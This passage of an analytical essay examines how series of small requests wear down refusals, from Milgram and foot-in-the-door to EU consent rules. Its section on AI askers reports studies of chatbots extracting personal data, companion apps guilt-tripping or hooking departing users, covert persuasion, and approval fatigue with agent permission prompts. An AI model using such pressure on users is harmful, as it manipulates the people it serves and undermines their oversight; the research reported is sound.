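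That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the prods always came in the same order. Only people who had resisted three prods heard the fourth, and they might have resisted a polite fourth prod too. Either way, cutting the limit from four prods to three would probably have stopped few people from going further. If the fourth prod worked as badly in 1963 as it did later, most of the men who reached 450 volts can't have needed it often.

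### Where people stop

Milgram listed nine features of the experiment that might explain the high rate of obedience, including Yale's reputation and the men's sense that they had promised to help, but he did not list the gradual increase in shocks. In *Another Look at the Milgram Obedience Studies* (1981), Stephen Gilbert argued that this increase helped explain the obedience because the small steps gave participants no obvious place to stop. A man who has just given 150 volts needs some reason why 165 would be wrong, and another 15 volts hardly provides one. If he stops anyway, he comes close to admitting that he should have stopped earlier. Dolinski cites Gilbert for a political version of the same process, in which new totalitarian regimes seldom demand very immoral acts at first but increase their demands over time.

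If Gilbert is right, people should stop where something changes in kind, and they mostly did. In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008), Dominic Packer pooled data from eight of the experiments. In every one, people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Refusals did not increase as he expressed more pain. Experiments with more refusals at 150 volts had less obedience overall, which was not true of refusals at any other voltage. In the 1963 version the learner made no such request, and all 40 men continued past 150 volts.

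In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Burger made his experiment less distressing by taking 70 adults only as far as the learner's first protest at 150 volts. Jarrett reports that 70% were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% in the version Burger was repeating. Of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts, 79% had continued to the end, so Burger could estimate how many of his own would have done the same.

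Those who passed 150 volts had just ignored a man asking to be let out, so they were already the people least likely to stop. The 79% would look much the same if passing that point had changed nobody, so it does not show that passing it committed people to the rest.

A larger problem is that these experiments can't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the authority of the person demanding them. To measure what the steps added, Milgram would have needed a group told to give 450 volts straight away. He had none in 1963, so there is no control rate. The students' guesses are a poor substitute, because people badly underestimate how often others will comply, even with a request to hand over a phone.

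Milgram also did not vary the size of the steps. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, compared 21 versions of the experiment, in which 323 of 740 participants gave the maximum shock. They coded the versions for 14 differences, such as how close the learner sat and whether the experimenter stayed in the room, but step size was not one of them.

The closest comparison in Milgram's experiments favours authority over small steps as the explanation for escalation. In three versions, nobody directed participants to raise the voltage, and The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments* reports that very few people who could choose the level went to the maximum. So closely spaced switches alone don't make people keep raising the voltage. But these versions removed both the experimenter's direction and the rule of raising the voltage one step per error, so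 they leave open how many people would have obeyed an experimenter who demanded the same voltage in three large steps. Milgram's results refute the idea that a cap on pressing after a refusal prevents escalation, but they don't show how much of the escalation was due to small steps.

### Longer series of ordinary requests

Experiments on everyday requests avoid the problem of authority, but very few go beyond two requests. In *Compliance Employing a Two-Feet-in-the-Door Procedure* (1981), Morton Goldman and colleagues made two smaller requests before the target request and found more agreement than after a single small one. This supports the sceptic, though a result for three requests may not hold for thirty.

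The "four walls" technique looks like a longer series. A door-to-door seller asks whether it is worth living healthily, then whether the body needs vitamins, and after a few more such questions offers a vitamin supplement. Refusing would seem to contradict the earlier answers. *Repeating “Yes” in a First Request and Compliance with a Later Request* (Guéguen, Joule and colleagues, 2013) tested a version on men walking alone in the street. A woman asked them to take home a 45-question survey about food and post it back. Before making this request, she asked some of them eight quick questions about odd jobs in the home. Nearly everyone would answer yes to some sets of questions (had they ever assembled a storage unit?) and no to others (had they ever installed a solar water heater?).

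| Before the target request | Agreed to take the survey |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Eight questions, mostly answered "no" | 60% |
| Eight questions, mostly answered "yes" | Over 83% |

The rise from 30% to 60% corresponds to an r of about .30, well above the foot-in-the-door average of .17, and the rise to 83% is larger. Results this strong should be replicated before anyone relies on them. Dolinski adds that the researchers reported how many men agreed to take the survey but not how many returned it, which they could easily have counted because they had handed out stamped envelopes. The study also had no group whose questions called for an answer other than yes or no, so it isn't clear whether saying "yes" raised agreement or saying "no" lowered it.

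More importantly, the eight questions were one small request in eight parts. None was a bigger request than the one before, and a storage unit has no bearing on what someone eats. Unlike the seller's customers, the men had no earlier answer to contradict. The experiment is closer to an ordinary foot-in-the-door with an unusually agreeable first request than to a series of growing requests.

Dolinski also questions whether foot-in-the-door works by changing how people see themselves, a doubt that matters more as a series of requests gets longer. Between an experimenter's two requests, people hear many others and refuse some of them. If every yes made them see themselves as more helpful and every no as less so, their self-image would keep changing all day, but people's views of themselves are fairly stable. He suggests that when a harder request arrives, people instead remember having agreed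 to something similar. If so, a series of closely related requests would work better than a mixed one, and a long gap would weaken the effect if people forgot the earlier requests. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction with a series of ten or twenty requests.

### The self-torturer

A person can end up in a terrible situation through a series of choices that each look sensible, even when no one is pressuring them. The philosopher Warren Quinn gave the standard example in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990).

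A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial goes from 0, which is off, to 1,000, and the difference between one setting and the next is too small for him to feel. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Every week the offer looks good, since he gets a lot of money for a change he won't notice. Eventually he is in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

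The man prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up the dial, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences form a loop, so he can't just look for the setting he likes best. Quinn thought he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. When he reaches that point, he will still prefer to go one setting higher. Quinn's answer therefore works only if a plan can bind someone who would now prefer to break it, which many theories of rational choice deny.

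Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) thought the puzzle's mistake comes earlier, in treating each step as painless. The man may notice no difference between settings 400 and 401 in a single comparison, but over many comparisons he might report more pain at 401 slightly more often. If so, the added pain of some steps outweighs the $10,000 for him, and ordinary reasoning would lead him to stop. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) similarly suggest that he is using a rule of thumb, ignoring the pain and looking only at the money because the two settings feel so alike. The rule is reasonable for a single choice, but following it a thousand times is disastrous.

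Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) accept that no single step has to be a mistake. The man wants a life without serious pain, and this goal is vague, just as no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't. No single turn of the dial defeats the goal, but he will fail if he keeps turning. So he has to stop somewhere, even though he can't show exactly where.

I find this last reply the most convincing description of how people fail at diets and deadlines, though it gives the man little help on any particular Monday.

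Quinn's device already has a waiting period. The man has a week to think before each step, and reaching the top setting takes about 19 years. The time would help him if he used it to compare next week's setting with 0, but not if he compares it only with this week's. A waiting period gives people the chance to make the comparison with 0 but doesn't prompt them to.

The story exaggerates the danger for software in one respect, because the man can never turn the dial down, whereas a user can withdraw most permissions, at least if they remember granting them. But withdrawing a permission won't recover money the software has already spent or messages it has already sent.

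### Salami tactics

The self-torturer has no opponent, but the economist Thomas Schelling described a similar process between adversaries in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about how states threaten and deter each other. People call it salami tactics because the aggressor takes one thin slice at a time, and no slice seems worth fighting over.

In Schelling's example, parents tell their child not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which isn't quite going in. If they let that pass, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades, a little deeper each time, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

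The parents could have enforced their rule at any stage, but each time they would have been making a scene over a few inches of water, having just tolerated nearly the same thing. Salami tactics therefore work best on a scale with no natural dividing line. Schelling thought a limit is easier to defend where everyone can see a difference in kind. "No weapons" is a clearer limit than "few weapons", and a river makes a better border than a line across a field.

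In Milgram's experiments, people stopped when the learner asked to be let out or pounded on the wall, but hardly anyone stopped merely because the number on the switch had gone up. Permissions can also change in kind or only in amount. Software that may read email and now asks to send it is requesting a new kind of permission, while software that may spend $60 and now asks for $80 is requesting more of the same kind. People who would resist the first change may allow the second.

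### How far a number of requests can reach

A simple model shows when a limit on the number of requests also limits how much an asker can gain. Suppose a person considers only how much each request adds to the last, and accepts any increase up to some size d. Starting from nothing, an asker can gain at most N × d from N requests, so ten requests can gain ten times as much as one.

In this case, a cap works as intended, because halving the number of requests halves the most the asker can gain.

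But the size of an acceptable step may grow. Someone who allows an app to spend $60 may think $20 more is a modest increase, while someone who already allows $6,000 may think the same of another $2,000. The senses often work roughly like this, since people notice a small added weight in a light bag more easily than in a heavy one. Suppose that people accept any increase of up to a third of what they have already granted. The fraction is only an illustration, although a 33% increase did seem to work in Wang and colleagues' low-ball experiment. Each request now multiplies the total by 4/3, so after N requests the total is:

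starting amount × (4/3)^N

After ten requests, this is about 17.8 times the starting amount. For a spending limit that starts at $60, the two assumptions give these results:

| Further requests granted | Each adds $20 | Each adds a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $80 |
| 5 | $160 | $253 |
| 10 | $260 | $1,065 |
| 20 | $460 | $18,920 |

The first step is the same in both columns, and the difference is still modest after five steps. Someone watching the early requests would have trouble telling which kind of series they were seeing.

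Milgram's series doesn't settle which assumption is better. Each step added 15 volts, so the percentage increase shrank as the shocks got stronger. The step from 15 to 30 volts doubled the shock, while the last one raised it by about 3%. If people accept increases of a third, he could have gone from 15 volts to 450 in 12 steps instead of 29. But more participants might have refused to continue, because larger steps are easier to notice.

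The model also leaves out the risk of refusal, which is a drawback of taking many steps. If a person has a 95% chance of accepting each step, they have about a 60% chance of accepting ten in a row and about a 23% chance of accepting 29. Splitting a large request therefore helps the asker only if smaller steps make refusal sufficiently less likely.

To see how much less likely, we can write the chance of agreeing to a request as e^(−R), where R is the person's resistance to it. Suppose a single request for everything succeeds 10% of the time, so R is about 2.3. The asker then splits that request into ten equal steps and needs a yes to all of them.

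| How resistance depends on the size of a step | Chance of agreement to all ten |
|---|---|
| In proportion to its square root | Under 0.1% |
| In proportion to its size | 10% |
| In proportion to its square | 79% |

In the middle row, each step meets a tenth of the resistance, but there are ten steps, so splitting gains nothing. Splitting helps only when resistance rises faster than the size of the step, as it would if people barely noticed small increases but strongly objected to large ones. Gilbert's and Schelling's arguments both assume this. Splitting also fails when people resent being asked at all, since even a tiny request then meets some resistance. The foot-in-the-door experiments suggest that one preliminary step helps a little on average, but their results can't be extended to ten steps.

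If the acceptable step has a fixed size, limiting requests per week limits how fast the total can rise. Going from $60 to $6,000 in $20 steps takes 297 requests, or more than five years at one a week. If the acceptable step grows by a third each time, it takes 17 requests, or about four months. Allowing only one request a fortnight would double that to eight months, which is only a little protection. Under either assumption, a limit per period slows the climb but doesn't stop it until the person starts refusing or there is nothing left to grant.

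A lifetime limit on requests does stop it, and is especially useful when the steps grow. Allowing 10 requests instead of 20 would reduce the final spending limit from $18,920 to $1,065. But whoever sets the number of requests has to know roughly how fast the acceptable step grows, and nobody has measured this for permissions. The starting amount matters too, because every later total is a multiple of it. An asker who starts at $120 instead of $60 ends up with twice as much after any number of requests.

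A very low lifetime limit on requests depends less on this knowledge, because it forces the asker to take large steps. To get from $60 to $18,920 in three requests, the asker would have to multiply the spending limit by nearly seven each time. People may still agree to that, as they agreed to hand over their phones, but they could at least see from each request how much more they were giving away.

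## When the asker is an AI system

Almost all of these findings come from people asking other people. Techniques that rely on obligation or embarrassment may be weaker when software makes the request, while those that rely on comparison or self-perception may not be. The evidence on requests from machines is recent and patchy. Researchers have tested single conversations far more often than repeated requests, and few of the requests were for permissions.

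### Early chatbots and robots

Adam, Wessel and Benlian published an early test of a chatbot in 2021, before large language models were in wide use. In an online experiment with 153 people, a customer-service chatbot asked users for feedback on the service. Users who had first received a smaller request agreed significantly more often.

The technique worked even though users might not have cared whether a chatbot found them consistent. One possible reason is that people often apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers they know have no feelings. Users in this experiment also complied more when the chatbot made small talk and expressed empathy, apparently because this gave them a sense of human contact. The chatbot asked for feedback on customer service, which isn't much of a good cause, so the result is slight evidence against the view that foot-in-the-door requires one.

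Lee and Liang reported in 2019 that foot-in-the-door also worked for a robot. The results for door-in-the-face are less clear. When researchers tried it with a robot, a surprisingly large share of people accepted the extreme request, and fewer accepted the small one than in Cialdini's original study. This would make sense if door-in-the-face depends on people feeling indebted to the asker. But people may also have accepted the extreme request because they didn't believe a robot would hold them to it.

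Repeated contact doesn't necessarily create a relationship. When a social robot urged people towards healthier habits over several sessions, the repetition did not strengthen their relationship with it. However, people who felt more attached to the robot responded more actively to some of its strategies.

### A ladder of commitments

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of a language model using the foot-in-the-door technique. In its second experiment, 9,950 British adults chatted with an AI model and could then sign a real petition. To sign, they had to give a name and email address and agree to receive updates, so signing included a small permission. The control group chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

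The researchers gave the models eight strategies. In one, called commitment escalation, the model led the person to state values they shared with the campaign, then an intention to act, and then an explicit pledge. This strategy raised the share who signed by 20.6 percentage points.

That is a large effect, but little of it is specific to the ladder. The eight strategies together raised signing by 19.7 points on average, and even the weakest, which gave people facts about the issue, raised it by 16.2. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on a comparison between two strategies is roughly four points either way. The ladder therefore did about as well as appeals to emotion or talk of future regret. Its steps also involved saying things rather than granting favours, so it resembles the vitamin seller's questions more than the soap survey.

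The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition. Like the organ donors, many of them may have favoured the action but not got round to it. That makes their agreement less worrying, although the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone.

### Ten minutes with a fundraiser

A second set of experiments compared AI models with people who persuade others for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. The first three measured changes of opinion on British political questions. The AI models were more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers.

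In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a typed conversation, usually about ten minutes long. Some talked with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Others talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to explain what donations achieve. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject.

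Compared with the control group, people who talked with the canvassers gave 6.6p more on average, and people who talked with Claude gave 21.3p more. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, but most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts. A cap on the number of requests would not limit this increase in gift size. If the increase carried over to permissions, users would grant more each time they said yes.

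The canvassers were at some disadvantage because they normally talk to people in person, and here they had to type each message from scratch. In the opinion experiments, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. They attribute the lead mainly to the number of factual claims the AI could fit into a conversation.

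That explanation may not hold for donations. The researchers didn't slow the AI down in the fundraising experiment, and in the petition experiment the strategy built on facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures. Still, a cap on the number of requests doesn't limit how much persuasion comes with each one. Each of the email assistant's three weekly requests could be a line of text or a ten-minute conversation.

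The experiment provides very little evidence about repeated requests, because each person had one conversation and made one decision about the bonus. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on commitment escalation, but they rated it higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had influenced them, probably because they just found it more convincing. Claude's instructions also called for a different strategy.

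In September 2026, a median of four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. If giving more the first time had made people see themselves as generous, those who had talked with Claude should have given more the second time too. The result is weak evidence against this change in self-image, because the gap was long and many people in every group may have given something the first time. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether further conversations would sustain or increase the effect on giving.

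### A chatbot that keeps asking

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* is more directly about repetition. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or one of three instructed to collect personal details. Of these three, one simply asked, and another answered the user's question before asking. The third also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

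More than 90% of the people who talked with the three data-seeking chatbots revealed something personal, and more than 80% responded to every request. When the researchers offered a voluntary form before the conversation, 24% gave at least some details and 6% completed it. The form is a poor control, though, because skipping a form is easier and less awkward than leaving a question unanswered in the middle of a conversation.

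Comparing the three chatbots is more useful, because they asked for personal details about equally often. Users were uncomfortable in about a third of conversations with the chatbot that simply asked, and in 19% of those with the chatbot that helped first. One person felt interrogated. Nobody reported discomfort with the sympathetic chatbot.

Some people protected themselves by lying. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, which either contradicted the recruitment company's records or were obviously invented. Thirty-three of them had talked with one of the two blunter chatbots, four with the sympathetic one and three with the ordinary one. The blunter chatbots collected more details in total, but some were worthless.

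Users therefore felt very different amounts of pressure from similar numbers of requests, and those who felt the least pressure were also less likely to hold back the truth. A cap would treat the three chatbots alike. It would limit how often each could ask, but it would not prevent a promise of confidentiality that the developer does not intend to keep.

Permission prompts also take away the option these users had of giving a false answer. One participant who didn't want to give a chatbot their name called themselves Knight and carried on talking. A user can't give an email assistant fake permission, so they have to say yes or no.

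### When the user says goodbye

AI companion apps offer conversation, friendship or romance, and many earn more when users stay longer. A user who says goodbye is declining to continue, and the app can accept that or try again.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye.

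The rate of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The most common kind expressed surprise that the user was leaving so soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies suggested that leaving would hurt the companion, and about a sixth tempted the user with a reason to stay.

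The researchers then tried the replies on 1,161 adults who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and just said goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell (control) | 0.23 | 16 |
| Guilt: the companion exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |
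| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hook: the companion has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, and the hook worked best by a wide margin. Part of its advantage may be unrelated to manipulation, because almost any unfinished remark invites an answer and a friendly farewell closes the conversation. The experiment had no group that received an innocent question, so it couldn't separate the two effects.

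Sending another message also doesn't mean agreeing to stay. Of 250 people who replied, 43% answered politely, and some reassured the AI companion or offered to talk later, but about three quarters said again that they were leaving.

Guilt did not explain the extra messages in any group, even the one whose companion pleaded. Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, while anger led people in all five groups to write more, often to tell the companion off. These results weaken the case that guilt would make door-in-the-face work when software is asking. But these people had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and a user who has talked with one every night for a year might feel differently.

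The hook, the most effective reply, also caused the least trouble for the company. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed people one of the exchanges and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the guilt reply scored 70, the neutral farewell 46 and the hook 43. People rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to leave. Complaints and cancellations are therefore a poor way to detect hooks.

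The audit can't show that any company intended these replies. Users create many of the characters on some of the apps, and a model that imitates human conversation will sometimes answer a goodbye with a protest because people do. But the result for Flourish suggests that a developer who doesn't want such replies can avoid them.

A cap on permission requests wouldn't apply to any of this, because the companion doesn't ask for permission and the user's goodbye doesn't look like the kind of refusal that starts a lockout.

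### Clicking yes all day

The best figures on permission prompts come from programming agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's agent, Claude Code, by default asked for approval before every command and file change. These requests are honest in that the agent asks because it is about to do something, and the developer gains nothing by wearing the user down. If anything, Anthropic would like fewer requests, since interruptions slow its customers down.

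Users nearly always say yes to an AI system's requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The two figures may cover different users and different commands, so the increase doesn't show that people have become less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't show that people approve commands without reading them. If 97% of the commands are harmless, someone who studies every one will approve 97%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, which suggests that they can be critical when a question seems worth their time. But people often send back a plan to ask for changes, so the two rejection rates aren't really comparable.

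To find out whether users notice danger, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The refusal rate also fell as testers saw more prompts. About 17% refused the dangerous command early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue.

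There are reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic published them to argue for replacing the prompts with its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also doesn't say how it decided when the dangerous prompt would appear. If it appeared after a set time, people who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and some of the fall from 17% to 5% would reflect differences between fast and slow clickers.

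Taken at face value, though, the figures count against caps as well as prompts. Fatigue accounts for the drop from 17% to 5%, but 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. A cap that prevented fatigue entirely would still leave most users approving it. These testers either hadn't learned what to look for or had assumed from the start that they could trust the agent.

Many users also stop the questions. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules approve anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly any command. 62% of users had either told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command or switched off its permission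 checks altogether.

This is the email assistant's target request in another setting. Many programmers have granted something close to standing permission, and the agent didn't have to press them for it. Anthropic didn't ask them why. Some were surely tired of the prompts, and others may have wanted to leave a long task running overnight, which they can't do if the agent stops to ask.

Claude Code's auto mode uses automated checks instead of asking the user, but it goes back to asking if the checks block three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge an agent that the checks have just stopped several times. By Anthropic's figures, the user would catch about one dangerous command in seven.

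### Honest fatigue and deliberate pressure

A companion app that pleads with users not to leave and a programming agent that asks permission for every command both get answers that reveal little about what users want. A developer can remove the pleading without taking away anything users need, but limiting how often the programming agent may ask forces it to do less or act without asking. Acting without asking can leave users worse off than asking them when they are tired, since tired users still sometimes refuse.

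Honest requests can also make a user more likely to agree to a later request that serves the developer. With 40 drafts a day to approve, the email assistant's user will have answered more than 50 prompts by the second afternoon. If the request for standing permission then appears in the same kind of box, the user may approve it out of habit. This resembles foot-in-the-door, but it doesn't depend on the user forming any view of themselves. The routine prompts, which the weekly cap ignores, may do more to get that approval than any of the three requests it counts.

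Anthropic reported only what happened within a session, so we don't know whether a night's rest restores the user's attention. A prompt that looks different from the routine ones might also interrupt the habit. Researchers could easily test this by making the same request for standing permission after 5 routine prompts for some users and after 50 for others.

### What changes when nobody is embarrassed to ask

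People may find it easier to refuse a machine, since they can't hurt its feelings or lose its friendship. The polite goodbyes suggest that some of the awkwardness of refusing remains, but the absence of any effect of guilt suggests that much of it disappears. Neither result comes from comparing a machine with a person. Hackenburg and colleagues did make that comparison, but they didn't tell participants which one they were talking to, so the experiment can't show how people treat an asker they know to be software.

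Software lacks the reluctance that restrains human askers, so it will keep asking unless its developer makes it stop. The Stanford students greatly underestimated how many people would grant a second favour after refusing a first. Someone who makes that mistake gives up too early, which protects the people they would have asked again.

The cost of asking also used to give people some protection. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and brought in less than 7p more than no appeal at all, which means no charity could raise money that way. An AI conversation costs far less, so a developer can profit from requests that hardly ever succeed. That advantage is clear without an experiment, but we would need one to learn how people respond to the hundredth request from the same assistant, and none of these experiments went on for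 that long.

They also did not test what an AI asker could do with a long memory, since the asker in each conversation was talking to a stranger. An assistant that had kept a user's answers for a year could use them to choose when to make its next request and how to word it. It could also honour a refusal from months earlier that the user had forgotten, which most human askers would fail to do.

One developer can divide a series of requests among several agents. Roboticists have explored a version of this in which small robots approach a person one after another, at different times and places, to encourage the same behaviour. The experiments with human askers suggest which sequences would still work if different agents made the requests. Foot-in-the-door worked when a stranger made the second request, so agreeing to a calendar agent's small request could make a person more likely to agree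 to an email agent's larger one. Door-in-the-face and the low-ball failed when the asker changed.

That prediction assumes that users see two agents as two askers. If both carry the same company's name, users may see them as one, and the other two techniques could then work across agents too. Nobody seems to have tested this with permissions. Either way, if each agent caps only its own requests, five agents could make 15 requests a week.

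## Existing limits on asking again

If five agents can split a series of requests among themselves, a cap has to specify whose requests it counts. Legislators, courts and phone makers have already had to decide this and the other details of a cap, in very different ways.

| Rule | What it counts | When the asker may ask again |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | A very large platform's requests to use personal data, separately for each purpose | A year after a refusal |
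| French guidance on cookies | A website's requests for consent | About six months after an answer |
| EU Council's position on cookies, October 2026 | Requests for consent, separately for each purpose | At least four months after a refusal |
| US Regulation F | A debt collector's phone calls, separately for each debt | Up to seven calls in seven days, but not within seven days of a conversation |
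| Android permissions | System prompts, separately for each app and permission | After two denials, only if the user reinstalls the app |
| Apple's tracking prompt | System prompts, separately for each app | After an answer, only if the user reinstalls the app |
| US rule on questioning suspects | Police questioning on any subject | When a lawyer is present, the suspect restarts the conversation, or 14 days have passed since custody ended |

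The middle column can matter more than the waiting time. A company that may ask once a year for each of ten purposes can make ten requests a year, more than a company limited to four a year in total.

### Once a year for each purpose

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies such as Google and Meta that the European Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and users. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs consent for certain uses of personal data, such as combining a person's data from two of its services. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the text, states that after a refusal the gatekeeper "shall not repeat its request for consent for the same purpose more than ...".

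Read literally, this lets a company that is refused on Monday ask once more on Tuesday before it has to wait. Draft guidelines from the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, point to a stricter reading, in which the year starts when the user answers (2025). The draft lists circumstances in which a gatekeeper may ask again before the year is up, and these exceptions would hardly be needed if gatekeepers could ask everyone again the next day.

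The draft also says a gatekeeper should not present a slightly different request within the year if it wants the same data for essentially the same purpose. Comparing data and purpose is a better test than comparing the words of two prompts, and the email assistant's lockout could use it. But a request for a new purpose still starts a new count.

The year begins only when the user actively agrees or refuses. If someone closes the prompt without choosing, the gatekeeper can't use the data, but it may ask again until they choose. It must still obey consumer law, which may require it to let people put off the decision. The draft treats people who close the prompt as undecided, although many do so because they don't want what it offers. They could start the year by clicking "No", but only if they knew that closing the prompt doesn't start it.

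Refusals are also hard to record reliably when users aren't signed in. When users sign in, the gatekeeper can store their answer in their account and respect it on every device. Otherwise, the draft recommends a cookie, a small file in the browser, that records the refusal without a unique identifier. If the user deletes the cookie or switches to another device, the gatekeeper may ask again. People who clear their cookies to protect their privacy will therefore see more requests than people who keep them. A more reliable record would have to identify the user, which many people who clear their cookies want to avoid.

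These details could still change. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final guidelines in the last quarter of the year.

The Act may have increased the total number of requests. *Europe's digital competition law can give users more effective control*, an early analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, warned that gatekeepers would have to seek consent more often because the Act bars them from relying on some other legal grounds for using data. It recommended that the Commission ask gatekeepers for independent studies of how users respond. Testing this forecast would require counting the prompts people see.

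Enforcement of Article 5(2) has so far focused on what happens to people who refuse consent, rather than on how often companies ask for it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between consenting to personalised advertising and paying for a subscription.

The Act can cover virtual assistants, so a gatekeeper's email assistant could fall under it. But Article 5(2) would limit only requests to combine or reuse personal data in the ways it lists, not requests for permission to send messages or make payments.

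### Six months for cookies, or four

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, makes a looser recommendation for websites. Its *Questions and answers on the amending guidelines* (2021), in an English translation, calls it "good practice to keep the choices for a period of 6 months". Six months is not a fixed limit, because the right period depends on the site and its audience.

CNIL's advice to store choices for six months applies to a yes as well as a no, unlike most limits on nagging. A site that follows it also returns to people who agreed, which gives them a chance to change their minds. CNIL also treats silence differently from how the draft guidelines for gatekeepers do. If visitors ignore the banner and carry on browsing, the site must assume they have refused. But the advice on storage concerns choices users have "expressed", so it is unclear whether a site should remember this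 silent refusal for six months or may show the banner again on the next visit.

The EU may soon have a binding limit on asking again. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*, an Austrian news report, the Commission wanted websites to wait at least six months after a refusal before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission also wanted browsers to let people state one preference that applies to every site.

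In the Council, where the member states negotiate, a revised text from the Cypriot presidency kept the six-month limit and applied it to companies that place cookies through other firms' websites, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that a later draft kept the limit and a one-click refusal but dropped the browser setting.

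On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its position, which cuts the wait to four months. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) confirms that the browser setting has been removed entirely. Kosmo mentions the four-month wait only after a refusal, while *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a German news article, says it applies after either a yes or a no. The article adds that Germany wanted three months, with exceptions that would let sites ask even sooner, and voted against the Council's position along with Austria and Estonia.

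None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin only when its members have agreed on their own position. They had proposed 1,840 amendments by the summer. Lider's Croatian report *Kraj cookie bannera?* (2026) says the lead negotiators wanted committee votes before February 2027.

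Publishers and business groups object to having to wait before asking again. In a joint position with other business chambers, the Polish business confederation Lewiatan (2026) asked the EU to revise the six-month block. Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model in Digital Omnibus* reports that the associations called the proposed limits "disproportionate and unworkable" because they would make consent harder to obtain. Media companies rely on advertising, and a refusal can reduce what an advert earns. That is a reason to want more people to agree, but it doesn't show that a second request three months later would reveal what they prefer.

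Losing the browser setting matters more to users than losing two months of the wait. With a setting that every site had to respect, a person would refuse once. Without it, someone who regularly visits 100 websites and always refuses may have to do so 200 times a year under a six-month wait, since each site can ask twice. A four-month wait raises that to 300, and Germany's three-month wait would make it 400.

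### A ban with no number

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, forbids online platforms to design their interfaces "in a way that deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service", or that otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission may issue guidelines on specific practices named in the article, including "repeatedly requesting" a choice "where that choice has already been made", especially through pop-ups.

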